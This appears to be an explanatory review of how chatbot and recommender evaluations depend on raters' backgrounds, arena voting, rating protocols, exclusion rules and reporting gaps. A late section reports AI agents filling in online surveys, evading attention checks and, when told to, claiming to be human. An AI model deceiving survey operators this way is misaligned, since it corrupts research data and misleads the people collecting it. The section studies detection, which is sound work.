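Three large studies recorded who their raters were in enough detail to compare demographic groups. Their designs differ in what they can separate.

DICES has the strongest design for isolating the effect of the rater, because every rater judged the same conversations. Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity, and kept 104 after removing 19 for poor work. The conversations were short and adversarial, meaning that people had tried to provoke the chatbot into saying something unacceptable.

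Agreement among raters of the same ethnic group varied between groups, and which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters had significantly higher inter-rater reliability than other groups, but White raters agreed most, and multiracial raters least, when agreement was measured as the share of raters who gave the most popular answer. Neither result means that one group found the chatbot more dangerous than another did. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic characteristics matter more than others for safety judgments.

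Even this unusually large panel leaves few raters in each group when it is divided by demographics. Suppose the rate at which individuals call conversations unsafe has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Comparing the 21 Asian raters with the 25 White raters would then reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. For two groups of 10, such as young Black raters and young Asian raters, the difference would have to be about 19 points. Adding conversations would hardly help, for the same reason that it hardly helped with the three raters of A and B.

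Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, aimed for a wider range of people. They recruited 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, to hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models from 2023. Participants wrote their own prompts, scored up to four models' answers on a slider, and continued with the one they liked best. A third of the conversations could be about anything, a third were about the participant's values, and a third were about something controversial.

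The ranking of the 21 models varied with region. One model fell four places among participants in the United States, another fell seven places in Asia, and a third rose seven places in Africa. Noise and choice of topic could have contributed to these large shifts. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random from the whole sample, the ten leading models were hard to separate, and any one region supplies far fewer people than the full study. Participants also chose what to talk about, and some models did well on controversial subjects and badly on everyday ones, or the other way round.

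The researchers could partly check whether topic explained the variation, and found that it explained some but not all of it. Background predicted what people discussed more often than chance would explain. For example, older people talked more about travel and elections, and participants in every other region asked about abortion less than Americans did. But most clusters of similar prompts contained a mixed group of people, who still disagreed about the answers.

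The effect of language is harder to separate from that of country. PRISM includes only English speakers, many of whom presumably use another language at home, so a regional difference in its data could reflect culture, proficiency in English or both. Finch and colleagues admitted only native speakers, so neither study can show how a film recommender's score would change if its raters were reading in their second language.

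Kirk and colleagues also used PRISM to simulate one part of the public choosing for the rest. Each simulated panel selected its favourite model, and they checked how well that model suited other people. Panels of 10 or 20 were more likely to pick a poor model than panels of 100. In the American sample, a panel of 100 men tended to choose worse for the population than a panel of 100 people of all genders. A panel of 100 white people chose slightly better for the population as a whole than a representative panel, but worse for everyone who was not white. No choice satisfied everybody, since even the most popular model was a participant's favourite at most 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others.

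In the largest recent study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models, two at a time. Each conversation lasted at least three turns, and every message went to both models. The study reports 119,890 judgments, but each comparison produced five, so there were about 24,000 comparisons, roughly one per person.

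A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. One model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, the same model came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. The overall winner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came first in the older groups in both countries.

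Ranks exaggerate small differences, and many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so some shuffling would occur even between groups with identical tastes. Such shuffling may account for most of the ethnicity and politics figures. Noise is a less likely explanation for the age figures, because the study used only three age groups, which makes each one larger and its ranking steadier. Age could still affect rankings partly through topic, since participants again chose their own. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and sells access to this kind of sample.

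### When demographics explain little

Outside dialogue, *Creativity Benchmark (2025)* collected preferences between pieces of marketing text and found hardly any effect of age. Ratings of the models were similar from age 25 to 64. Larger shifts appeared only among the youngest and oldest participants, in groups that had each supplied fewer than 200 judgments, so chance could easily have produced them. However, most of the models were within 0.15 of the average on the benchmark's strength scale, a gap that corresponds to one model winning 54% of the time, so there was little difference between them for age to affect.

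A broader objection is that demographic labels are a poor substitute for opinions. Aroyo and colleagues themselves describe demographics as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. Two people of the same age and ethnicity may want different things from a film recommender.

The follow-up study with PRISM participants gives this objection some support. Kirk and colleagues had the 530 people talk to several versions of a model without knowing which was which. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants preferred a version trained on everyone's earlier PRISM ratings to the original model by 4.3 points. Also tailoring the model to each participant's preferences added only 1.5 points. If people's tastes differed greatly and the method could learn them, tailoring should have added more.

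Telling a model only a participant's age, gender and employment status worked worse than any of this. The average rating was 52, against 59 when the model received a summary of the person's stated preferences and past choices. Much of the difference came from length, since the prompted models wrote shorter answers and participants liked longer ones. The test also depends on what a language model guesses about, say, a retired woman, and that guess may be a stereotype.

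In a parallel experiment, GPT-4o simulated each participant using their demographics and self-described values. Given the real transcripts, it identified the participant's favourite of four models 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own scores matched their rankings 69% of the time, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100%. GPT-4o ranked the four models almost correctly for the sample as a whole, so the difficulty lay in predicting individuals. A newer model might do better with the same profiles.

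A demographic label such as age can be a poor guide to individual preferences and still affect a study's result through the makeup of its sample. Suppose younger people prefer B to A by 0.4 points on average and older people by only 0.2, with equal numbers of each, so that the average lead is 0.3. If personal preferences have a standard deviation of 0.3, as assumed before, age explains just 11% of the variation in them and is a poor guide to which system a particular rater will like. Yet a study that recruited only younger people would report a lead twice as large as one that recruited only older people, however many raters each used.

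### A leaderboard with 82 million votes

This problem is most acute in public arenas. Chatbot Arena, which has operated as Arena since January 2026, is by far the biggest. In June 2026, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that it had over 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite its rankings when they release a model, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

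Arena's voters are people who heard of the site and chose to use it, not a sample drawn from a population. Angelopoulos compares the site to a democracy, in which voting is "the mechanism that allows us to represent people", but Arena lacks an election's register of voters and known turnout.

LMArena, as the company then called itself, argued in 2025 that anonymous battles, changing prompts and a rotating set of users reduce bias. Anonymity does prevent voters from favouring a brand, but rotation helps only if new users differ from old ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion (2025)* notes that the site also limits votes per network address and tries to block bots. Those measures protect against cheating, but they do not make honest voters more representative of the public.

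Suppose that A and B enter such an arena. Among AI enthusiasts, 44% prefer B, perhaps because A is more fun to test. Among everyone else, 58% prefer B. Enthusiasts make up 20% of the people who might use a film recommender but 80% of the arena's voters. Then:

- share of potential users who prefer B: 0.2 × 44% + 0.8 × 58% = 55.2%
- share of votes that B can expect: 0.8 × 44% + 0.2 × 58% = 46.8%

The arena's expected result is wrong by 8.4 points, enough to reverse the winner. This error doesn't depend on the number of votes, which affects only the random error, as the next table shows for votes from different people.

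| Votes | Margin of error (95%) | Typical distance from the true 55.2% | Chance that B comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 9.8 points | 23% |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 8.5 points | 2% |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | 8.4 points | almost none |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.1 points | 8.4 points | almost none |

Collecting more votes from the volunteers shrinks the margin of error that a leaderboard usually prints beside a score, but it doesn't bring the score closer to the truth, so a wrong score looks more certain. A random sample of only 35 potential users would typically be as accurate as the million volunteers.

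The remedy is to weight the votes. If the arena's operators knew which voters were enthusiasts, they could count each enthusiast's vote as a quarter and every other vote as four, which would restore the 55.2%. The result would be less precise because it would rest mainly on the minority of other voters. A sample of 1,000 weighted votes would be only about as precise as 310 unweighted ones. Petrova and colleagues weight their own results this way, using census figures for age, ethnicity and politics. Weighting corrects only for characteristics that the researchers recorded. If voters prefer A because they are enthusiasts, whatever their age, weighting by age does not correct the result.

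Arena's public log cannot be used for such a correction because it records only a scrambled identifier for each voter, made from the network address. The size of Arena's selection error is therefore unknown. The numbers above are invented, and the real error could be much smaller.

The evidence on whether raters represent other users is indirect and mixed. *compar:IA (2026)*, a report on an arena that the French government runs, acknowledges that its volunteers are disproportionately people interested in AI or digital tools, and that visitors may write short prompts to test the models instead of using them for real tasks. When Kirk and colleagues applied the same ranking method to PRISM and Chatbot Arena votes, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM and some small open models did significantly better. But PRISM's participants talked about values and controversies, while Arena's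 prompts leaned towards tasks such as coding, so the rankings may not differ because of who took part. Chen and colleagues found no trend in which of two fixed models won during 2024, even as new voters kept arriving. The choice between models evidently did not depend much on when a voter joined, but this finding doesn't cover people who never visit.

If a company wants to know what people who enjoy comparing chatbots think of its model, then those people are the right voters. But their votes don't by themselves show that people in general prefer the model.

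CRS Arena, the equivalent for conversational recommenders, has both kinds of error. Its 474 conversations amount to about 53 for each of the nine systems. Even if every conversation counted towards a comparison, a system's win rate would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so the order of the middle systems is largely uncertain. More users would reduce that margin, but would not show whether people who try out nine experimental recommenders have the same tastes as people who want a film.

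Having other people rate the transcripts does not fully solve this either, because the transcripts still depend on who the original users were. Joko and Hasibi's Prolific workers were a better documented panel than those users, but they could read only the conversations the users had chosen to hold. If the users mostly asked for well-known films, the ratings give little evidence of how the systems handle obscure ones.

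### Reading a study that does not say who its raters were

The paper on the HGCRS recommender reports results from three raters but doesn't describe the raters. Readers can still draw some conclusions from such a paper, depending on the size of the lead and the kind of question.

In the four-group study, switching between groups of students and crowdworkers typically changed the Likert gap between two chatbots by less than 0.2 standard deviations. B's lead over A is about 0.3 standard deviations, so a different lay group might have found a lead of roughly 0.1 to 0.5. If the unnamed raters were developers, a shift of 0.4 could put B slightly behind. These shifts are averages over several pairs of old chatbots, and the gap for a particular pair could change more. Still, they suggest that not knowing the raters' background is a serious problem when the lead is 0.3 standard deviations and a minor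 one when it is a full standard deviation.

Failing to report raters' backgrounds matters less for questions of fact than for questions of taste, because careful raters of any background should mostly agree on the facts.

When a paper doesn't describe its raters, they may still have been suitable. But readers can't extend the result to any particular population, and if a later study disagrees, they can't tell whether it contradicts the first or just used different raters.

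### What researchers can ask raters to reveal

Collecting background data puts raters' privacy at risk. In DICES, raters signed a consent form for the detailed demographics, described themselves after finishing the task, and could choose "Prefer not to answer" for any question. The published data link each person's gender, ethnicity and age group to all of that person's judgments. Two genders, five ethnic groups and three age groups make 30 combinations. With 104 raters, each combination has between three and four people on average, and some may well have only one. Someone who knew that a colleague had taken part could perhaps find that colleague's opinions on 350 conversations, many of them about race or politics.

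PRISM collects more information about its raters, including religion, marital status, education, and countries of birth and residence. In a country with few participants, two or three of these details could be enough to identify someone. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes, searched the text for personal details and forbade users of the data to identify anyone, but they acknowledge that some risk remains because the conversations are sensitive.

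With participants' consent, the researchers used the same codes in the follow-up to match people to their answers from two years earlier. Removing that link would have made the dataset safer, but the researchers could not then have shown that people's use of chatbots changed much more than their stated preferences. Only 530 of the original 1,500 participants took part again, so the follow-up has its own selection problem.

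The conflict is worse for small panels. If the group behind A and B published the age, gender and first language of each of its three raters next to their scores, colleagues could work out who gave B a 2. The group could instead describe the raters together, for example as native English speakers in their twenties and thirties who use chatbots daily and had no part in building either system. This would protect the raters and tell readers roughly whose views the ratings can represent, but nobody outside the group could check whether one kind of rater was responsible for B's lead.

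## Details of the protocol that change the result

Even with a full description of the raters, B's lead would be hard to interpret, because similar people give different answers when researchers ask them in a different way. The clearest demonstration used chatbots that are now obsolete, but it is still useful because the rating methods it tested remain in use.

### Five methods and the same chatbots

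*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared Facebook's BlenderBot chatbot with three other versions that each differed from it in one respect. The full version had 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), extra training on purpose-built dialogues, and a minimum reply length of 20 tokens (pieces of words). Of the other three, one had no minimum length, one had only 90 million parameters, and one had learned only from Reddit posts.

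Crowdworkers compared the full version with each rival by five methods:

- Pairwise, by reply: the rater chats and, at every turn, picks the better of two replies, one from each chatbot.
- Pairwise, by dialogue: the rater reads two finished conversations between people and chatbots and picks one.
- Pairwise, self-chat: the same, except that each chatbot has been talking to itself.
- Single, by reply: the rater chats with one chatbot and marks each reply as human-like or not.
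- Single, by dialogue: the same rater gives the chatbot a score from 1 to 5 at the end.

Evaluators don't choose directly between chatbots in the last two methods, so Smith and colleagues repeatedly drew ratings of two chatbots at random and counted how often the full version scored higher. The table shows how often the full version won on humanness.

| Method | Against no minimum length | Against fewer parameters | Against no dialogue training |
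|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, by reply | 79% | 54% | 93% |
| Pairwise, by dialogue | 77% | 61% | 54% |
| Pairwise, self-chat | 83% | 55% | 61% |
| Single, by reply | 52% | 52% | 62% |
| Single, by dialogue | 59% | 66% | 73% |

In the last column, the win rate for the same two chatbots ranges from 54% to 93%. That gap is too large to be due to chance. The 93% comes from a few dozen conversations, with a margin of error of about 9 points, and the 54% comes from a few hundred choices, with a margin of about 6.

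The full version won every comparison in the table, but the size of its advantage and which feature seems to matter most both depend on the evaluation method. A researcher who judged whole dialogues would conclude that the minimum length made the chatbot seem far more human and that dialogue training hardly helped, while one who judged individual replies would rank dialogue training first.

Part of the range comes from how the choices are counted. The 93% is the share of conversations in which the rater preferred the full version in most turns after the first. Counting each choice separately gives 84% for those turns, or 81% for all six. A majority rule magnifies any advantage. If five independent choices each had an 84% chance of favouring one chatbot, that chatbot would win the majority 97% of the time. A paper could therefore report either 81% or 93% from the same data, and Smith and colleagues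 chose the rule that separated the chatbots most.

Conversation length also matters. Between 69% and 74% of raters, depending on the question, preferred the smaller chatbot's first reply, probably because it more often opened with a greeting. From the second reply on, the larger chatbot was usually level or ahead, so evaluating only first replies would have reversed the result.

Smith and colleagues suggest that people in a conversation easily notice a reply that makes no sense in context, while readers of a transcript may miss it. They also suspect that showing two replies side by side draws attention to their length. They treat a higher win rate for the full version as a sign of a better method, because they expected that version to be better. But a method can be sensitive to differences users don't care about. Someone looking for a film uses one recommender at a time, so they never see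 a longer answer next to the one they got. For that person, the 52% or 59% in the first column could be more realistic than the 79%.

### Why scores from different papers cannot be compared

Smith and colleagues found that the single-chatbot scores depended strongly on the day they were collected, perhaps because the mix of workers changed. They therefore had raters score all four chatbots over the same period. They spread the work for the pairwise methods over several weeks.

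They do not report how large the daily shifts were, so assume that the average score varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If raters score A and B on the same day, the shift cancels out of the difference between them. If they score A on one day and B on another, the shifts add an error to the difference with a standard deviation of 0.2 × √2, or 0.28 points, which is almost as large as B's lead. Collecting more ratings on each day would not reduce this error.

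That calculation applies to one team repeating its own procedure. Two papers usually also differ in their method, questions and recruitment, and raters' standards rise over time, so the team behind B has to collect new ratings of A.

### The question

In Smith's single-chatbot method, raters marked 70% of the full version's replies as engaging, 70% as human-like and 44% as interesting. For the version without a minimum reply length, the figures were 71%, 67% and 35%. Whether longer replies helped therefore depends on which quality was rated. Engagingness barely changed, but the version without the minimum scored lowest of the four versions on interestingness.

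The choice of question mattered much less when raters picked between two replies than when they rated a single chatbot. Smith and colleagues suspect this is because the single-chatbot page showed all three questions together, which may have encouraged raters to distinguish between them.

A more radical change is to ask raters to record what the chatbot did instead of giving an opinion of it. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) introduced ABC-Eval, in which raters mark whether each reply shows a particular behaviour, such as contradicting something the chatbot said earlier. The paper compared ABC-Eval with Likert ratings and pairwise choices, using the same 400 student conversations as the four-group study. With 32 conversations per chatbot, the self-contradiction label distinguished five of the six pairs of chatbots at the 5% significance level. A Likert rating of each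 dialogue's consistency distinguished two pairs, and pairwise choices about consistency distinguished one.

Some of that advantage may be due to the statistical test. ABC-Eval yields about 15 answers per conversation, and a test that treats them as independent overstates the evidence, as it does when three raters supply 300 ratings. The behaviour labels are also slow to collect. All 16 take about 26 minutes per dialogue and the smaller set the team recommended takes about 15, while Likert ratings of the whole dialogue take under three. Still, two teams that report on "consistency" could reach different conclusions because one asked raters for an impression and the other counted contradictions.

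### The scale

In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) tested four scales on replies from three chatbots in 50 Reddit conversations. Forty Mechanical Turk workers used each scale to judge readability and coherence. On two of the scales, workers scored the chatbots' replies relative to an anchor, a human reply with a given value.

| Scale | Reliability, readability | Reliability, coherence | Correlation between the two qualities |
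|---|---|---|---|
| Likert, 1 to 6 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Any number, with the human reply fixed at 100 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Any number, with a formula setting the human reply's value | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Ranking from best to worst | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

These figures appear to describe the average of all 40 raters, because they all fell when Santhanam and Shaikh split the raters into a faster and a slower group. If so, by the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three raters' readability scores would have a reliability of about 0.10 on the Likert scale and 0.59 with the fixed anchor. The real gap may be smaller, because the 0.95 used for the fixed-anchor estimate is the only reliability figure in the table that was not statistically significant at the paper's threshold.

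Santhanam and Shaikh recommend the anchored scales for their reliability, but the last column suggests a drawback. With an anchor, ratings of readability and coherence were very strongly correlated, while on the Likert scale they were almost uncorrelated. Raters may have stayed close to the number they were shown, a possibility Santhanam and Shaikh raise, or they may have shown a halo effect.

They also report that people who had never rated chatbots before were more reliable than those who had. But the inexperienced groups had 22 to 33 members, compared with 7 to 18 in the experienced groups, and averaging over more people increases reliability regardless of experience. For judgments of readability, correcting for group size nearly removes the difference on the Likert and ranking scales.

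### Order and instructions

Raters' standards can drift as they work. Suppose the three raters of A and B read all of A's transcripts first and gradually become more lenient, so that by the end they score a transcript 0.6 points higher than they would have at the start. B's transcripts come 100 places later on average, which is half the session, so the order alone gives B a 0.3-point lead. Mixing the transcripts at random removes this bias and requires no extra ratings, but a reader can't assume that a team did it.

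Order also matters within a conversation. In Smith's study, ratings of late replies predicted the final score better than ratings of early ones, possibly because raters remember the end best or because conversations open with greetings, which give raters little to judge.

The instructions also determine how much raters have to keep in mind at once. In the first pilot of ABC-Eval, raters looked for four to nine behaviours in each task, and alpha was 0.18. After the team split the work into tasks with one to four behaviours, alpha rose to 0.49. Part of the increase came from a change of raters, since alpha rose only from 0.39 to 0.50 among graduate-level raters alone.

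### Pay and screening

The ABC-Eval study tested three groups of raters: students, Mechanical Turk workers and professional raters from SurgeHQ. Each group had two weeks to label five conversations in all eight tasks. Before starting a task, raters practised on three conversations with known answers, and those who made more than one or two mistakes on the third could not continue. Only the SurgeHQ group finished, because too few students took part and too few Mechanical Turk workers passed the training.

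The trial cannot separate the effects of pay, skill and selection, so it doesn't establish that professionals are better raters. SurgeHQ's raters earned about $20 an hour, compared with about $10 for the other two groups, and a SurgeHQ employee had picked SurgeHQ's raters for their good work on past projects. Finch and colleagues acknowledge that pay might explain the result.

Higher pay does not guarantee careful work. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) paid $15 an hour for the same survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in 2025 and got far worse answers on Mechanical Turk. *Empathetic Dialog Generation with Fine-Grained Intents* (Xie and Pu, 2021) offered $0.40 plus a $0.10 bonus for a task expected to take 15 minutes, which is $1.60 an hour before the bonus. Neither study varied pay while keeping the workforce the same, so they don't show how much pay changes ratings.

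Training can also change what a rating measures. Raters who pass ABC-Eval's test have learned to apply the researchers' definition of a contradiction, which is useful when the question is factual. If researchers trained raters the same way to recognise a "good recommendation", the scores would partly reflect the researchers' taste.

### Which ratings to throw away

Screening happens before the work and exclusion after it. Exclusion is riskier, because the researchers may already know how each rater scored the systems.

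In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) had each worker talk to six chatbots in random order and score each conversation from 0 to 100 on seven statements. One chatbot was deliberately broken. It answered with random lines from other conversations, after the researchers had replaced some of the words. They kept only the workers who scored the broken chatbot significantly lower than the other five.

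The rule doesn't require workers to agree with each other or with an expert, and it catches people who give everything a high score. In the first round, 173 of 249 workers passed (69.5%), and in an identical second round, 139 of 248 did (56.0%). Scores from pairs of workers who failed were almost unrelated, while those from pairs who passed typically had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7. Workers who failed spent slightly longer on each dialogue than those who passed, so a rule that rejected fast workers would have missed most of them. But telling a working chatbot from a broken one is easy, so passing doesn't show that someone can distinguish between two good ones.

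Xie and Pu instead checked workers against an expected answer. Workers sorted chatbot replies into good, okay and bad, and three of the ten dialogues in each batch also contained a human reply. The researchers kept a batch only if the worker had rated at least two of those human replies good or okay, which reduced 24,000 answers to 21,630. The human replies came from the same collection of dialogues that the winning chatbot was trained on, so the rule may have favoured people who liked that chatbot's style. The effect can't have mattered much, because raters called 49% of the winner's replies good on dialogues from that collection, compared with 21% for the runner-up, and dropping a tenth of the answers cannot create such a gap.

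B's lead is more sensitive to which raters are dropped. Suppose that 30 raters each read 10 dialogues from each system, with the spreads assumed earlier. B's lead, calculated separately for each rater, would have a standard deviation of about 0.55 points. Dropping the three raters who most favoured A would add about 0.10 points to the overall lead. Dropping the nine who most favoured A, about the share that failed Ji's test in the first round, would add about 0.27.

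Few researchers would do this on purpose, but it can happen gradually. A group finds no significant difference, notices that some raters were very fast, removes them and tests again. Three optional exclusion rules, such as for speed, attention checks and repetitive answers, give eight possible datasets. If the eight results were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 34% instead of 5%. The datasets share most of their ratings, so the real chance is lower, but still above 5%.

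Researchers can disagree widely about what counts as a bad response. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that a 2022 paper concluded that fewer than 3% of the responses to its questionnaire came from humans. Later papers dispute this and attribute most poor responses to careless people.

Smith and colleagues excluded anyone who wrote very short messages, typed several messages in capitals, repeated the first message, used offensive language or greeted the chatbot again after the fixed opening "Hi!". An honest participant could easily break the last rule. But they applied the same rules to all five methods and removed a failing worker's ratings from all of them, so the exclusions could not favour one method. A group comparing A and B can also guard against biased exclusions by writing down its rules before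 seeing any scores and by also reporting the result without exclusions.

### A repeat by the same team

Ji and colleagues ran their whole evaluation of ten chatbots twice, with new conversations each time. The chatbots' overall scores in the two rounds correlated at 0.969, which is strong evidence that the procedure gives stable averages even though workers chose their own topics.

The correlation is weaker evidence about similar chatbots. In the first round, six of the ten chatbots scored well above the other four. The correlation would still have been 0.92 if the second round had given those six one score and the other four a lower one, without ranking the chatbots within either group. For a study of two systems, a better guide is how often both rounds gave the same result for a pair. At the 5% significance level, they agreed on 82% of the 45 pairs. The other eight or so pairs differed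 significantly in only one round or changed direction. The correlation was also lower, at 0.646, for whether the chatbot was obviously a machine, the question closest to Smith's measure of humanness.

In a third round, workers had to discuss a topic taken from the chatbot's assigned personality instead of choosing their own. The overall scores had a correlation of 0.984 with those of the first round, so this change hardly affected the ranking.

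All three rounds used the same team, platform, statements and exclusion rule. If the statements led raters to score long replies higher, or the rule excluded a certain kind of honest rater, each round would have repeated the error. A correlation near 1 shows that new workers following the same procedure give similar results, but not that the scores are valid or that another team could reproduce them from the published description.

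### Answers from language models

None of these exclusion rules was designed to catch raters who pass the work to a language model. Older estimates of how many do this are now mostly out of date. The best known, from 2023, is that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a model, but their task was to summarise text, which models do well and many people find tedious.

In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a short survey on privacy and flagged participants who admitted using AI, who copied a question and pasted in outside text, or who pasted at least once per open question. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, which has since closed. Each group had only about 50 people, and nobody knows for certain which answers came from a model. Guntuku's figure of about 1% for AI-assisted submissions is lower, but it covers studies of all kinds, many of which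 ask for little writing.

Agents, programs that operate the browser and complete the whole survey, are a separate problem. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 6% to 41% of participants failed tests designed to detect agents, depending on which of seven platforms they came from. Among people tested in person, 2.4% failed. If the tests catch every agent and honest people online fail as often as those tested in person, roughly 4% to 40% of participants were agents.

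Prolific's own detector for AI agents flagged all 125 surveys that agents had completed and none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The results are still compatible with error rates of up to about 2.4% in either direction, and the study's lead author works for Prolific.

Ordinary attention checks, such as an instruction to select a certain answer, no longer stop agents. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine agents through a survey 40 times each in early 2026 and recorded which checks caught them.

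| Check | Agents caught on every run |
|---|---|
| Cloudflare, which looks for automated traffic | none |
| Question about AI use | none |
| Invisible box that people cannot tick | one |
| reCAPTCHA, which scores how human a visit looks | two |
| Log of attempts to paste text | two |
| Instruction hidden in an invisible part of the page | five |

The last three rows concern different agents, so those three checks together would have caught all 360 runs. But that combination was chosen after seeing the data, and newer agents may avoid it. It could also exclude honest people. In Xu and Malkin's study, 30.7% of responses involved some copying or pasting, so their rule required a pattern rather than a single event.

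Asking people whether they used AI identifies only those willing to disclose it. In Xu and Malkin's tests, the agents from Anthropic and Perplexity disclosed that they were AI after almost every survey they completed, and Google's agent refused to take part. Rilla and colleagues told their agents to claim to be human, and only one of the nine regularly disclosed AI use. A request not to use AI is still worth including because it made Anthropic's agent refuse on all 30 attempts, although it had no statistically significant effect on people.

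Blocking copy and paste can backfire. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29% of responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Time limits don't help much either, since the people they suspected of using AI took longer than the rest.

Written text was the most promising sign of an AI agent. In Rilla's study, the agents' open answers differed from people's far more than their timing or their scores on a 0-to-10 scale did. The study compared group averages, so it doesn't show that a researcher can reliably recognise a single AI-written answer. Still, this is a problem for rating studies, because a rater who only clicks on numbers leaves almost nothing to check. Smith's pairwise methods required a written reason for each choice, which now also gives researchers text to check for AI use, although the requirement wasn't designed for that.

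For A and B, the damage depends on how the agents score. If 8% of the raters were agents that scored both systems equally, a true lead of 0.3 would shrink to 0.28, and with 41% it would shrink to 0.18. Agents that score one system higher are more dangerous. Model judges tend to give longer replies higher scores, so if B writes more than A, agents might rate it a full point higher. If 30% of the raters were such agents, they could produce the entire lead of 0.3 even if people liked the two systems equally. Copies of the same model would also tend to give similar scores, so alpha could rise as the share of agents grew.

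## What published studies leave out, and what happens when they are repeated

Suppose the paper about A and B does not mention the order in which the three raters read the transcripts. The researchers may have shuffled the transcripts and forgotten to say so. They may never have shuffled them, or a mistake in their code may have caused the raters to read all of A's transcripts first without anyone noticing. If the transcripts were shuffled, only the report is flawed, and B's lead is unaffected. Otherwise the study itself is flawed, and the reading order could explain B's lead.

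When a paper doesn't mention a step, readers can't tell whether the researchers skipped it or just didn't report it. A step they got wrong can also look sound on paper, because they believe they did it properly. Surveys of published papers can therefore count missing details, but counting flawed studies requires asking for the original files or running the studies again.

### What surveys of papers have counted

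Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from six computational linguistics conferences held in 2024 and 2025. All the papers used people to judge longer pieces of machine-written text, and dialogue was the most common task, with 40 papers. They checked each paper for 20 details that matter for repeating or interpreting a study. The table shows some of the results.

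| Detail | Share of papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that the raters judged | 98% |
| Number of items | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Anything about the raters' background | 71% |
| Guidelines given to the raters | about 50% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Recruitment platform | 35% |
| Pay | 29% |
| Limits of the human evaluation | 19% |
| Statistical measures | 9% |
| Power analysis to set the sample size | 0% |

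These percentages overstate how fully papers report their methods, because Mei and colleagues counted any mention of a detail, however incomplete. Even so, the median paper reported 7 of the 20 details, although about 15 or 16 should apply to a typical study. Only five papers reported more than 13. Among papers that gave the number of raters, the median was three, so the study of A and B is typical in this respect.

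Deciding whether a paper reports something is also a difficult rating task. On five test papers, the student readers agreed with the lead authors on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. (Kappa, like alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.) The reporting percentages could therefore be off by several points. Mei and colleagues also report their own agreement inconsistently. The passage they offer as a model of good reporting gives 73% with a kappa of 0.54, perhaps because the two sets of figures come from different rounds of checking.

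*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covered more papers in less depth. It used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. On a test set, the model matched the agreed answers about as well as two people matched each other (alpha of 0.61 and 0.59). The papers gave some information on recruitment for 90% of tasks, expertise for 87% and the number of items for 86%. They reported raters' language proficiency for only 24% of tasks and whether raters had any training for only 19%. They also documented system evaluations less fully than dataset building. Reporting improved until 2021 and then levelled off, even though the main conferences introduced a checklist in 2022.

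The two surveys' recruitment figures, 90% of tasks in one and 35% of papers in the other, measure different things. A phrase such as "we recruited graduate students" describes a recruitment method without naming a platform. The larger survey also included dataset building, and it found its papers by searching titles and abstracts for words about annotation, which favours authors who treat the human work as important. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that their rates may be too optimistic for this reason.

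Surveys also differ in what they count as reporting the number of raters. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, examined 116 papers from 2018 to 2022 and could not determine the number of raters in 59 of them (51%). That is more than twice the 23% in the newer survey. Reporting may have improved, but the older count was also stricter, because it required the total number of different people. A statement such as "three workers rated each reply" gives the number per reply but not the total. Joko and Hasibi's study, for example, had three raters per item and 109 in all. Card and colleagues found that three raters and 100 items was the most common combination at a 2019 conference, but there too, three could mean raters per item or raters in total.

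Dialogue makes up about a seventh of the papers in the newest survey and a fifth of the 116 older papers, so these figures are only a rough guide to dialogue research. They do show that the problem still matters as model judges replace human raters. At the EMNLP conference, the share of papers on longer generated text that used human evaluation fell from 55% in 2023 to 41% in 2025. But researchers increasingly use the remaining human ratings to check model judges, and Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in how those papers describe their raters.

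### Which missing details point to a missing step

When a paper does not report a step, Kunilovskaya and colleagues do not assume it was skipped. That is the right default for judging a single paper, but some omissions are more suspicious than others.

Most of the 71% of papers that leave out pay probably describe studies that did pay their raters, since workers on a crowdsourcing platform do not work for nothing. None of 284 papers mentions a power analysis, most likely because hardly anyone did one. A group that had calculated its sample size in advance would have every reason to report it, since the calculation justifies the number of raters.

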